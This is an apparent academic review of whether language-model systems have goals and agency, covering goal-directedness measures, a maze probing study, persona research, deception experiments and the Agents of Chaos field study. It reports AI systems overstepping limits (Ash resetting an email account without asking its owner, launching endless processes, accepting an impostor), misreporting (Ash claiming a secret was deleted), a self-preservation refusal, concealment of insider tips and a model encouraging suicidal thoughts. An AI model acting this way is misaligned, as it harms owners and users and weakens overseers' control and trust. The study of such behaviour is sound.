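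But the footballer didn't invent football, and she may play because her parents took her to a club when she was six. Her hunger and her enjoyment of company are partly products of evolution. Excluding AI because its goals come from outside would therefore be the double standard that Jeff Sebo warned against.

A goal can belong to an animal even when someone else put it there for their own purposes. For generations, farmers bred sheepdogs to herd because they wanted to control their sheep. The urge to herd still belongs to the dog, which may try to round up children in a garden where nobody wants it to. The sheepdog is a counterexample to the possible reply that nobody else owns the footballer's hunger because evolution has no purposes, whereas a booking program serves its designer's purposes.

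A better reply is that the dog and the footballer have something at stake. They can starve or be injured, while a failed booking harms the traveller but not the program. This difference is real, and it is the strongest part of the biological argument. But it shows only that organisms have some needs of their own, and a pet sheepdog doesn't need to herd to stay alive.

To explain why herding is the dog's own goal, an enactivist can say that habits also sustain themselves. Barandiaran and Almendros say something like this about people, whose habits form an identity, such as being a philosopher who wants to write well, that guides what they do. But a booking program's stored notes also shape what it does, and what it does produces new notes. Barandiaran and Almendros might answer that a habit fades without practice, while a file stays on the disk whether or not the program uses it. But an engineer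 could make unused files fade too, and it is hard to believe that this would make the program an agent.

Another reply is that people can revise the goals they received. A man brought up to take over the family farm can decide to become a nurse instead. That ability is important, but a bacterium lacks it, so anyone who counts the bacterium as an agent must treat revision as a requirement for self-government and not for agency in general. Chai and Railton note that people still specify the end goals of most AI agents and leave the agents to form plans and sub-goals. Such agents don't show the revision that self-government requires, even if they often change their plans.

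So knowing that a designer supplied a goal doesn't settle whether the goal is the system's own. Anyone who says it isn't has to identify something else the system lacks, either a stake in the outcome or the ability to reject the goal, and say which kind of agency requires it.

### Agency without life or consciousness

Other philosophers define agency by how a system works, so an artificial system could be an agent without being alive or conscious. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) start from the idea that some things are up to an agent. It is up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off a table, but not whether it sheds hair. It isn't up to a Mars rover whether it explores.

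In their model, an agent's actions and the goals it forms always depend on three things: what it has learned and achieved as an individual, the ways it can act, and its environment. The actions and goals then change these three things. They call an agent's behaviour "authentic" if it relates back to the agent's own experience. This is much less demanding than authenticity as Formosa and colleagues understand it, because the agent doesn't have to reflect on its values.

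A bacterium is the enactivists' clearest example of an agent, but it doesn't meet this standard, which a machine could meet. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil say that single-celled organisms regulate themselves, but that their reactions seem to depend entirely on what kind of organism they are.

They concluded in 2024 that language models were "not agents yet", but suggested how someone might build an agent. It would combine an architecture from Park and colleagues (2023), in which simulated characters remember their experiences, with tools like those of Coscientist, which uses a language model to plan and run chemistry experiments. Many products now combine memory with tools, so their conclusion needs rechecking. Two copies of a booking program might make different bookings after a year because they had served different travellers, which would satisfy part of the definition. It would be harder to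 show that either copy had formed new goals because of its history.

Chai and Railton don't set a threshold at all. They list seven capacities that come in degrees:

- Representing the environment, the system's own state and the actions open to it.
- Having or acquiring goals, and using resources to pursue them.
- Estimating how valuable each action would be.
- Choosing and starting an action on that basis.
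- Planning a series of actions and monitoring progress.
- Learning when results differ from expectations.
- Doing these things more or less without outside control.

The list doesn't include life or consciousness. A sponge larva, which swims towards light and finds a place to settle on a reef but can't plan, has a low level of agency. So does a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and starts when it detects dust. Chai and Railton see little reason to think that current AI agents have conscious experiences, but they include Claude Code among their examples of digital agents. They also point out that people already treat corporations as agents, fining them and holding them to agreements, although a corporation has no single mind.

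The list is easier to apply to a machine than the enactive conditions, but it includes "having or acquiring goals" as a capacity, and Chai and Railton don't say exactly what makes something a system's goal. That is the idea that most needs explaining, and Barandiaran and colleagues had found the same gap in earlier definitions. Chai and Railton also write that AI agents will share with people a "fundamental concern" with having freedom, security and resources. But a good planner would often try to get resources because they are useful for almost any goal, so trying to get them doesn't show that the planner is concerned about anything.

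Which account is more useful depends on the question. A manager deciding what a booking program may do unattended needs to know how well it plans, learns and pursues a target, not whether it has a metabolism. If she wants to know whether anything can go well or badly for the program itself, the seven capacities don't help, while the enactive account at least gives a reason to answer no. Even for the first question, a list of components is not enough, because a program can have a planner and a memory without consistently pursuing anything. She would need experiments on its behaviour to find out whether it does.

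## Language models under test for goal-directedness

A booking program that finds the cheapest fare to Lisbon every week may not be trying to save money. Suppose the travel site lists fares from cheapest to most expensive, and the program always clicks on the first one. If the site starts sorting by departure time, the program will still click on the first fare, whatever its price. A second program compares every price on the page but treats Swiss francs as euros, so it often buys the wrong ticket. Despite its worse record, the second program is the better candidate for having the goal of saving money, because it chooses fares by comparing prices.

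Whether a system completes a task is weak evidence of whether it is pursuing a goal. It may succeed by following a learned routine, or fail because it lacks an ability, even if everything it does is directed at the goal. Since 2024, researchers have developed several tests that try to avoid these problems.

### How well a goal predicts choices

Dennett held that it makes sense to attribute a goal to something when doing so helps predict its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

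To calculate it, a researcher picks a possible goal and works out how a system with that goal would behave. A skilled system would behave differently from a clumsy one, so the researcher makes a separate prediction for every possible level of success. Each prediction assumes that the system acts as randomly as it can while still succeeding that often, which avoids adding assumptions about how it works. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name.) The score is how much better the best of these predictions does than chance:

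$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D} \left(\ln \pi'(D \mid \text{Pa}_D) - \ln \frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's actual policy, $U$ is the possible goal, and $\Pi_U$ is the set of predictions based on that goal. $D$ is each decision, $\text{Pa}_D$ is what the system can take into account when making it, and $|D|$ is the number of options. The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat.

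Suppose the booking program repeatedly chooses between two fares and takes the cheaper one with probability $p$. If the possible goal is to save money, the best prediction is that the program will take the cheaper fare with exactly that probability. The formula then reduces to

$$\text{MEG} = p \ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p) + \ln 2$$

For a program that takes the cheaper fare 90% of the time, this gives $-0.095 - 0.230 + 0.693$, or about 0.37.

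| How often it takes the cheaper fare | Score in nats per choice |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.37 |

MacDermott and colleagues use the example of a mouse looking for cheese. They get 0.19 if the mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time and 0.69 if it always does, matching the table.

The score measures evidence of goal-directedness. Suppose the program takes the cheaper fare in nine out of ten choices. A program that favours cheap fares 90% of the time is about 40 times as likely to produce that record as one that chooses at random. Longer tasks can provide more of this evidence, so raw scores from different tasks aren't directly comparable.

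The last row of the table looks odd because a program can score 0.37 for the goal of saving money even if it takes the more expensive fare nine times out of ten, as one built to earn its vendor commission might. Its choices are as far from random as those of a program that takes the cheaper fare nine times out of ten. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest putting a minus sign in front of the score of any system that does worse than chance.

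The measure was tested on simulated agents crossing a small grid beside a cliff. As the agents' choices became more random, the scores fell towards zero. Enlarging the target from one square to as many as four also lowered the score for reaching it, even though the agents still behaved perfectly, because a system is more likely to reach a large target by accident. The score stayed higher when an algorithm searched for whichever goal fitted best, because the agents always headed for the nearest target squares and so looked like agents whose goal was only those squares.

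*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) treats this kind of ambiguity as a problem for every such measure. It asks how anyone could distinguish a tennis player who wants to win a match from one who wants to win it by a certain margin. On this view, a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system, so nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. But a score can depend on the chosen goal and test conditions without being a matter of opinion, just as speed depends on the chosen reference frame. Researchers can use the score to compare systems if they test the same goal under the same conditions.

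MEG has more serious limits when the system is a language model. Any program that always gives the same output in the same situation fits the "goal" of producing exactly that output, so scoring a model on its own text provides very little information. A researcher has to measure the text's effects on something else, and the calculation may be impractical in a large environment. MEG also measures behaviour only under the conditions tested. The program that clicks on the first fare gets a perfect score of 0.69 for as long as the site sorts by price. Showing that it isn't looking for the cheapest fare requires changing the conditions, as in Kenton and colleagues' causal definition of an agent. The program that confuses francs with euros gets a low score, because MEG doesn't separate a program's aim from its ability to achieve it.

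### Whether models use the abilities they have

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tackled the problem of ability. They define goal-directedness as a propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they score it as

$$GD = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{able}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

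$R_{\text{actual}}$ is how well the model does, $R_{\text{random}}$ is how well random actions would do, and $R_{\text{able}}$ is how well the model would do if it made full use of its abilities. Suppose random stacking produces a tower 15 cm high on average, and a model that could build one of 18 cm builds one of 17 cm. Its score is two-thirds. A model that is bad at measuring blocks could build a lower tower and still score 1 if it did the best it could.

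The tests took place in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. There were four main tasks:

- Build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, after measuring them with an unreliable instrument.
- Given the heights, divide all the blocks into two towers as equal as possible.
- Work out the two towers and also build them, although one action in five goes wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes appear.
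- Do the same without knowing the heights, so that measuring comes first.

Everitt and colleagues also tested the abilities behind these tasks one at a time. For example, they asked a model only to find the height of one block, or only to build a particular pair of towers. They then used the model's error rates on these smaller tasks to simulate how well it would do on the whole task if it used its abilities just as fully.

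The measuring task is the clearest example of what the researchers were testing. Each reading has a typical error of 10% of the block's height. If a model measures an 8 cm block and an 8.5 cm block once each, it will put them in the wrong order about a third of the time. If it averages 16 readings of each, this falls to about 4%. In the instructions, the researchers told the models that repeated readings would help and that there was no limit on how many they could take.

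Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring blocks was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and continued without taking them. In another run, on the simplest task, it measured the two most promising blocks four times each and built the tallest tower possible.

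Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, and their results on the measuring tasks were so close to full marks that the shortfall might have been chance. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building towers when told exactly what to build, but lost that advantage when it also had to plan them. The models came in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" modestly improved its performance, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it worse, but even the encouraged model fell well short of what it could do.

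The result can't be explained solely by models doing worse in long conversations, whatever the task. Everitt and colleagues checked this by leading the Gemini models through the parts of a task one by one in a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves.

Competing goals are harder to rule out. Developers may have trained these models to give short answers and finish promptly, which would discourage a sixteenth measurement. A model that skimps on measuring might therefore have a strong goal of being brief and only a weak goal of building the tower. Everitt and colleagues accept that they measured only how far a model pursues the goal in its prompt. They also assume that small tasks take less motivation than large ones, which is plausible but not certain.

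All eight models are now old, and the study left out reasoning models because they often made up the environment's replies. Newer tests have used other methods, so they don't show whether current models would score higher. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tests agents that operate a computer for the opposite fault, "blind goal-directedness", which means continuing with a task when they should stop or ask. Another language model judges each run, recording separately whether the agent showed an undesirable intention and whether it carried it out, so this test also separates what an agent tries to do from what it is able to do. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) describes a stock-trading simulation in which every agent tested drifted from its goal to some extent, especially when objectives competed. Kirgis and colleagues' research agents, which ran on a much stronger model than any of the eight, also stopped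 early, though poor judgement could explain that.

An agent may neglect the dull parts of a job and still push ahead when it should stop.

### A language model in a maze

A model that makes a bad move may not be pursuing the goal, or it may be pursuing it but have the goal's location wrong. We often can't tell which from its behaviour alone. In February 2026, Arghal, Chen and colleagues looked inside a model to find out, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*.

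Arghal and colleagues used GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open-weight model from OpenAI. The model received a text map of a square grid showing its position, the walls and the goal, and it moved one square at a time. The grids measured from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and wall density ranged from 0, an open floor, to 1, a maze with no loops. For each of the 30 combinations of size and density, they generated ten grids and ran the model ten times on each. They stopped a run when it reached 1.5 times the number of steps in the shortest route.

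The model made more mistakes and its choices varied more as the grids got larger and the walls denser. Arghal and colleagues then rotated, reflected and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. These changes leave the route just as hard, and none significantly affected the model's performance. A model that had only learned to head down and to the right would have done badly on many of the altered grids.

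Some variants included a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When there was no door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its bad moves took it towards the key. In another variant, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in about 67% of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than on the same grid without a key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from games that keys matter. If so, an association from training was interfering with its pursuit of the goal in the prompt.

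To study the model's internal states, the researchers trained probes. A probe is a small program that learns to predict a fact from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes while producing its output. The researchers recorded activations at three depths in the network, just before the model began reasoning about a move and just after it finished. They trained one probe to predict what was in each square of the grid.

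The best version of the probe identified about 70% of squares correctly, and nearly 76% on 11-by-11 grids. A simpler probe, which could only add up weighted activations, identified 39% on the 11-by-11 grids. The best version nearly always marked the goal's true square, but it also marked some neighbouring squares and was poor at locating walls. Its single best guess at the position of the goal or the agent was off by less than two squares on average, even on the largest grids.

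Arghal and colleagues could then ask whether a move that was wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map.

| Wall density | Moves that were right on the real grid | Moves that were right on the decoded map | Real mistakes that were right on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 94.6% | No mistakes |
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
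| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

On average, the decoded map explained 57.9% of the mistakes. In these cases, the model seems to have been trying to reach the right place with an inaccurate map. Internal evidence is useful mainly because it identifies such cases. An observer who saw only the moves would have counted every mistake as evidence against goal-directedness.

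Luck may account for part of this figure. There are only four possible moves, and often more than one is good, so some mistakes will match even a wrong map. The map explained the fewest mistakes in full mazes, where the model made the most. Overall, the real grid predicted the model's moves slightly better than the decoded map did (about 87% against 82.5%), which would be surprising if the model were using exactly that map. Arghal and colleagues think the probe's single best guess hides the model's uncertainty. When they allowed for several possible positions of the agent and the goal, the match improved, but allowing more positions also makes a match easier to get.

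They also trained a probe to predict the model's next ten moves at once. The best probe got the first move right 41.5% of the time from activations recorded before the model reasoned, and 66.5% from those recorded after. From the earlier activations, it got the first five moves all right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline here, because a route across a grid often repeats the same move. Still, the activations seem to contain a rough plan beyond the next step. The map was harder to decode after reasoning, with accuracy falling from 75% to 60%, perhaps because the model had shifted from representing where things were to working out what to do next.

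A probe can find information that a network doesn't use. To test for this, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activations with ones from a grid where the goal or the agent was somewhere else. If the model used the information at the places where they had read the map, its moves should have changed. Replacing the activations in one layer at those places had no effect. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced activations in every layer at once, either where the model read the grid or immediately before it answered. The evidence that the internal map guides the model's behaviour is therefore incomplete.

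The study also covers only an easy kind of navigation. When Arghal and colleagues hid parts of the grid until the model came near them, it revisited places it had already been and walked into known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much more capable model, did the same. The researchers left this version out of the main study because they couldn't separate a lack of ability from a lack of goal-directedness, so the old problem returned in a task that was only slightly more realistic.

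### Whose goal it is

Even a model that crossed every maze perfectly would be pursuing a goal that the researchers had written into its prompt. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) explains such behaviour by the model's ability to continue almost any kind of text, including the words of a character who wants something. On this view, the model has no goals of its own, and an assistant that says it wants to help is a character the model is playing. The paper describes this as "role-play all the way down", meaning that there is no real self behind the character.

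The same paper concedes that the distinction starts to look moot once the character can send email or use other tools. Booking a flight has the same effect whether the goal belongs to the character or to the model. But the distinction still affects what behavior to expect. If the goal belongs to a character, changing the character should change the goal, while a goal that the model has acquired more deeply should appear in many roles.

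More recent work suggests that the assistant is more than a role the model can drop at will. *R²A* (2026) summarises the persona selection model, a theory that a model first learns to simulate many characters, and that later training and the current conversation determine which one appears. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) looked for the assistant character in models' activations and measured how close a model stayed to it. In a conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from the assistant and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping its activations within a safe range reduced the problem. So the character has a measurable basis inside the model, but a goal found in a short test may not last through a long conversation.

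*Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) suggests that a longer life and a lasting memory could narrow the gap between playing a character with needs and really having them, but it doesn't specify how much memory would be enough.

### Shkolnikov's standard

The strictest view of what would count as a model's own goal comes from research on deception. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, the independent researcher Shkolnikov (2026) imagines a machine that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and hides the fact, but nothing in it is trying to deceive anyone. Shkolnikov argues that experimenters have often wrongly inferred an intent to deceive from language models' outputs.

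His preprint reports experiments on two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. In one, he told each model to secretly choose one of ten numbers and reply only "DONE". When he later asked which number it had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten. Every run had been identical up to that question, so the model can't have settled on different numbers beforehand. When he put a secret number in the prompt, the models almost always reported it. A model's later account of its goal is therefore poor evidence that it had that goal at the time.

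He then gave the models the role of a trading system called Alpha, which had acted on a confidential tip. Before the models produced an answer, he measured the probability they gave to concealing the tip. This probability was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen when the manager reading the report didn't already know about the tip. Most of this effect appeared only with positively worded questions. Even so, it is evidence that the models weren't choosing at random, because they responded to whether concealment could mislead anyone.

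It was much harder to say what goal the concealment served. When Shkolnikov told the models that Alpha's objective was to maximise returns, they became more inclined to conceal the tip when concealment protected the profits, as expected. But they also became slightly more inclined to conceal it when concealment would forfeit the profits, whereas a system pursuing profit should have become less inclined. He treats this result as exploratory because the models didn't reliably pass checks of whether they understood the costs.

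In another experiment, he compared giving the models a reason to conceal the tip with telling them how to conceal it. Telling them how raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. The models could perhaps have worked out the tactic themselves, but giving them a motive evidently did not have the same effect as giving them the tactic.

Shkolnikov defines agency as behaviour driven by the system's own objective. A model's training and its input determine its response, apart from random variation, so an experimenter can always explain deception by an objective that came from one or the other. As far as he knows, no experiment on deception has shown that the objective was the model's own.

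This criticism is fair for the experiments he examines. In several, researchers gave the model a role, a motive or even an instruction to deceive, then treated the result as if it revealed what the model wanted. But his requirement becomes too strict when it counts training, like the prompt, as an outside source. Everything a trained model is disposed to do comes from its training and what it reads, so no experiment on such a model could meet the requirement, and failing to meet it is not evidence about any particular model.

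Shkolnikov also grants agency more readily to living things than to language models. He allows that bacteria and Venus flytraps can have it, because their surroundings don't fully determine their internal state. But a prompt doesn't fully determine a model's weights either, and a sheepdog's urge to herd is its own even though breeders supplied it. Shkolnikov suggests that learning through contact with the physical world might matter, but admits that this may not create an objective by itself.

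*AI Deception* (2023) notes a view at the other extreme: many functionalists, who define mental states by what those states do, would count it as evidence that an AI system has real beliefs and goals if attributing them to the system explains its behaviour. Other functionalists set stricter requirements for the internal states involved. The lenient version makes it too easy to attribute a goal from one scene in which the system plays a role, because the role may explain the behaviour just as well.

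A reasonable standard would separate goals that come from the prompt from goals that come from training. Researchers could credit a model with a goal of its own, in a modest sense, if the goal persists across roles and prompts that don't mention it, if the model finds new ways to pursue it when old ones fail, and if internal evidence shows that a representation of the goal affects the model's behavior. Shkolnikov himself describes the danger of an objective that survives changes in prompting and testing, so he seems to think this kind of persistence matters. Unlike his requirement, this standard can be met for some goals and not others. Alpha's supposed desire for profit would probably fail it, since the models concealed the tip even when that cost money.

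Developers can also use the difference to decide what to fix. If a booking program hides a cancellation fee because it was prompted to maximise sales, rewriting the prompt may be enough. If it hides the fee under every prompt, the cause is probably its training, and other products built on the same model may hide fees too.

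## Assistants left running with email and a computer

Most tests of goal-directedness in language models are short. An assistant that runs for weeks with its own email account and computer has far more time to lose track of its task, or to start something nobody asked for. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty AI researchers tried out a group of such assistants.

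The six assistants ran on OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that connects a language model of the user's choice to memory, tools, a schedule and messaging services. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Doug and Mira used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The assistants ran day and night, separate from the researchers' own computers, on virtual machines where they could run any command. They communicated by email and on the chat service Discord.

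OpenClaw keeps most of what distinguishes one assistant from another in ordinary text files. These hold the assistant's name, personality, operating instructions, long-term memories and facts about its owner (the person who set it up and controls its permissions). The scaffold inserts most of these files into the model's input at every turn. The assistant can edit all of them, including its operating instructions.

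The assistants' first job was to email a greeting to members of the laboratory, starting with only their names. The researchers could then ask for whatever they liked, and Shapira and colleagues encouraged them to try to break the assistants. The aim was to find out what could go wrong, so the study gives no failure rates.

A timer prompted each assistant every 30 minutes to go through a checklist, and assistants could also schedule tasks for themselves. Ash, for example, could have listed the steps for setting up an email account and worked through them overnight. The assistants rarely did this and instead asked their owners for detailed instructions. Ash did so even after its owner had told it to act autonomously. The scheduling software was faulty for part of the study, but the assistants didn't start planning their own work after it was fixed. People started most of what the assistants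 did, even though the assistants had been granted almost unlimited autonomy on their own machines.

### A download, a secret and a nine-day conversation

Doug had learned to download research papers, and a researcher asked it to teach Mira. Doug's command didn't work on Mira's machine. Mira noticed the downloaded file was suspiciously small, looked inside and found that the website had blocked the request. Doug suggested another address for the same site, which worked, and explained how its own browser was set up. They handled the problem competently, although failure was easy to see in this task.

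Ash did much worse when asked to keep a secret. A researcher who was not its owner emailed it a made-up password, asked it to keep the password secret, and later asked it to delete the email. Ash's mail program couldn't delete single messages, so Ash listed some alternatives, including resetting the whole account. It asked the researcher twice to confirm the reset but never asked its owner. The reset wiped the email set-up from Ash's machine but left the message on the provider's server, and Ash reported that the secret was gone. The owner, who had to reinstall the mail software by hand, wrote, "You broke my toy." Ash could have suggested changing the password instead.

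Other researchers tested whether the assistants would stop when they should. When Ash was asked to watch for changes to its files, it checked for about three minutes and stopped after finding no further changes. When the request also involved updating one of the files, Ash started two programs that would run forever and reported that the set-up was complete. A researcher then asked what would happen with ten such files. Ash correctly predicted that the programs would waste resources and be hard to shut down, but still offered to build a larger version.

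In another test, Ash and Flux had to reply to each other's messages. They kept going for at least nine days and designed a protocol for coordinating agents, which nobody had requested. The protocol is only weak evidence that either assistant had a goal of its own, because the researcher had started the conversation with a question about coordination and the instruction to keep replying was still in force.

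### Mirsky's scale and the assistants' rating

Shapira and colleagues rate the assistants on a scale from Mirsky's *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025), which adapts the levels for driverless cars to artificial teammates. Mirsky also worked on the study.

| Level | What the system does | Mirsky's example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Follows a fixed routine | A factory arm that repeats its movements even when the part is missing |
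| 1 | Supports what a person is doing | A grammar checker that suggests corrections |
| 2 | Acts alone on well-defined sub-tasks | A robot vacuum that cleans a room but needs help with new obstacles |
| 3 | Acts alone in some conditions, and decides when to hand control back | A surgical robot that stitches a wound but calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding |
| 4 | Acts alone continuously within constraints, though people can override it | A warehouse robot in a fenced area |
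| 5 | Acts alone in all conditions | A farm-management system that revises its own long-term strategy |

Shapira and colleagues put the assistants at level 2. They could send an email or run a command alone, but they didn't reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence and should go back to the owner. Level 3 requires a system to monitor its own limits and start the handover, so getting stuck and waiting for help is not enough. Ash wasn't stuck when it reset the email account, and it carried on past the point where its owner should have decided.

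The assistants could install software and rewrite their own instructions, which Shapira and colleagues consider appropriate to level 4. Their understanding was rated at only level 2, which suggests that people had granted them more autonomy than their understanding justified.

The assistants sometimes handed decisions back to their owners, for example by passing on suspicious emails. When a researcher asked both Doug and Mira to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied. Doug then warned Mira about the request, and Mira asked their owner which of them had been right.

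An assistant that often asks for help may still not know when to ask. Suppose it receives 100 requests and should hand back five of them. If it asks about all 100, it never exceeds its competence, but it has no useful autonomy. To reach level 3, it has to hand back those five and few others. The assistants asked for unnecessary help with routine steps and failed to ask about the reset.

### Whether knowing one's limits is part of agency

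Knowing one's limits is neither enough for agency nor necessary for it. A photocopier that stops and displays an error when the paper jams returns the job to its user at the right moment, but it isn't an agent. A man who floods his kitchen while mending a tap has misjudged his limits, but he is still an agent.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) argues that agency begins when action is organised around an aim. On this view, waiting or asking for clarification can be highly agentic if it keeps a system's behaviour in line with its aim and permissions. Unlike a photocopier, which stops because of a sensor, a good assistant would stop because continuing would defeat the purpose of the job.

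Nobody tried this with Ash, but an experimenter could test whether an assistant is responding to its owner's interests or only following a rule by varying how much harm a reset would do. If Ash's owner had a full backup and a spare mail program, a reset would do little harm and Ash would hardly need to ask. Without them, it should ask. An assistant that asked mainly in the second case would be responding to its owner's interests, while one that asked before every reset would only be following a rule.

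Mirsky's main subject, intelligent disobedience, also connects limits with aims. A guide dog refuses to cross the road when a car is coming, whatever its handler says. In the model that Mirsky describes, a system needs to do five things to disobey well:

- Keep hold of a standing aim, such as the handler's safety.
- Interpret the immediate request.
- Work out how the person plans to achieve it.
- Check the plan against the standing aim.
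- If they conflict, propose something else, ask, or refuse.

Ash's standing aim was presumably to serve its owner. It was asked to delete one message but planned to reset the account, and a proper check would have found the conflict. Shapira and colleagues think Ash failed to foresee that its owner would also lose the use of the email, which would make this a failure of knowledge. However, Ash had warned that a reset would delete every email and had called it the "nuclear" option. It had described much of the damage and still did what the person making the request wanted.

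That looks like more than poor reliability, because pursuing a standing goal includes weighing it properly against the latest request. A system that drops its goals whenever someone else makes a request hardly has them. But a system could pursue a goal very persistently without being able to judge its own skill. Level 3 is best understood as a standard for agents in the legal sense, who need to know when a decision belongs to their principal.

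### Which thing is the agent

Before we can say whether Ash is an agent, we need to know what "Ash" refers to. It could be the model, the model with its memory and scaffold, or a single run, from the start of a session to its end. Whether Ash survives a given change depends on which of these we mean.

| What happens | If the agent is the model | If it is the model, memory and scaffold | If it is a single run |
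|---|---|---|---|
| Four assistants use Kimi K2.5 | There is one agent | There are four | There are as many as there are runs |
| Ash starts a new session | It is the same agent | It is the same agent | It is a new agent |
| The owner replaces the model and keeps the files | It is a new agent | It is the same agent, perhaps much changed | It is a new agent, as in every session |
| Someone erases the files and keeps the model | It is the same agent | It is a new agent or a badly damaged one | The next run is a new agent anyway |

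The model alone is a poor candidate for the agent. Doug and Mira had the same model but responded differently when asked to move a file, and treating them as one agent would hide that difference. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) also excludes a language model that stores nothing between calls, because it has no memory and doesn't pursue goals across interactions.

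The case for treating a single run as the agent is stronger. When a researcher asked Ash about an earlier conversation, it replied that it woke up "fresh each session" and kept only what was in its memory files. In another test, a researcher pretended to be Ash's owner. Ash refused to cooperate in the conversation where it had become suspicious. In a new conversation, it had no record of this, accepted the impostor and altered its own files on request. On the single-run view, this behavior is consistent because the agent that accepted the impostor had never met them before.

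But on this view, Ash cannot do anything that lasts longer than a session, such as keep a promise or finish a week's work. People gave Ash such jobs, and its files were meant to make them possible. Shapira and colleagues use "agent" for the whole persistent service, including its memory and tools, which best fits how people dealt with Ash.

### Replacing the model

*Autoreflection* (2026) points out that any language model can run on OpenClaw's files. Suppose Ash's owner replaces Kimi with Claude overnight and leaves the files alone. In the morning the assistant still answers to "Ash", knows whom it works for and has notes on what it has agreed to do. Its skill, caution and readiness to give in to pressure may all be different, since these depend heavily on the model. Changing the model might also remove some problems. Quinn's replies about the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai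 kept breaking off with an error. Shapira and colleagues blame Kimi's provider for this, so Quinn would probably not have the same fault with another model.

Something similar happens in a hospital when a night doctor takes over from a day doctor. The new doctor reads the notes and carries on the treatment, but is still a different person. If the model is like the doctor, replacing it replaces the agent, but if it is more like one part of a larger system that includes the notes, the instructions and the job, the agent survives. The hospital survives the change of shift, which is why people also speak of groups as agents.

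Researchers could measure how much the model and the files each contribute by giving the same requests to Kimi and Claude, testing each model with Ash's files and separately with Doug's. If refusals and mistakes depended mostly on the files, there would be good reason to say that Ash had survived the change of model. If they depended on the model instead, "Ash" would be little more than a name and a set of notes.

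A year of good work is evidence that an assistant deserves more autonomy. But if the owner replaces the model, much of that evidence is about the old one, so the owner should test the assistant again, even if it has kept its name and its memory of every job.

An assistant may write about its own identity without having a lasting aim to preserve itself. One researcher, angry that Ash had published their name, demanded that it make amends. Ash agreed to remove names from its memory and to leave the chat server, but it refused to delete its whole memory file because it would then "cease existing as a coherent agent". Yet it deleted its memory files when the impostor told it to, so its refusal is poor evidence of such an aim.

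### Problems of identity and persistence

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, argue that uncertainty about identity undermines the claim that these systems are agents. They set four conditions that are necessary but not sufficient for being an agent. The assistants met some of these conditions better than others.

- **Identifiability.** An observer must be able to tell the agent from its environment and from other agents. The researchers could easily tell Flux from Ash. Flux itself once treated its own messages as those of a second Flux, and posted its source code so that the two could compare.
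- **Continuity.** The agent must remain recognisably the same during one run. Ash managed this when it kept refusing the impostor within a single conversation.
- **Persistence.** It must also remain the same from one run to another. Ash failed here when it accepted the impostor in a new conversation.
- **Consistency.** Its descriptions and actions must not contradict each other. Ash announced more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, then answered the next person who wrote.

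People usually meet these conditions because they have one body and one mind, and companies meet them because the law keeps track of them. Perrier and Bennett argue that language models have difficulty meeting them because of four features. A model stores nothing from one call to the next, its output is partly random, small changes in wording can greatly change what it does, and it deals with the world only through text. They accept that adding a record of earlier exchanges makes a model more coherent, but argue that any persistence then depends on how someone selects and summarises the record and isn't a property of the model.

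The argument about memory works well against a bare model but less well against a system that writes and rereads its own notes, as OpenClaw assistants do. Shapira and colleagues found this memory fairly unreliable, but engineers can reduce that fault. Randomness isn't a serious obstacle to agency either, unless it affects the system's aims and not only how it pursues them. *E. coli* tumbles in random directions and remains one cell, and a person asked the same question twice rarely uses the same words.

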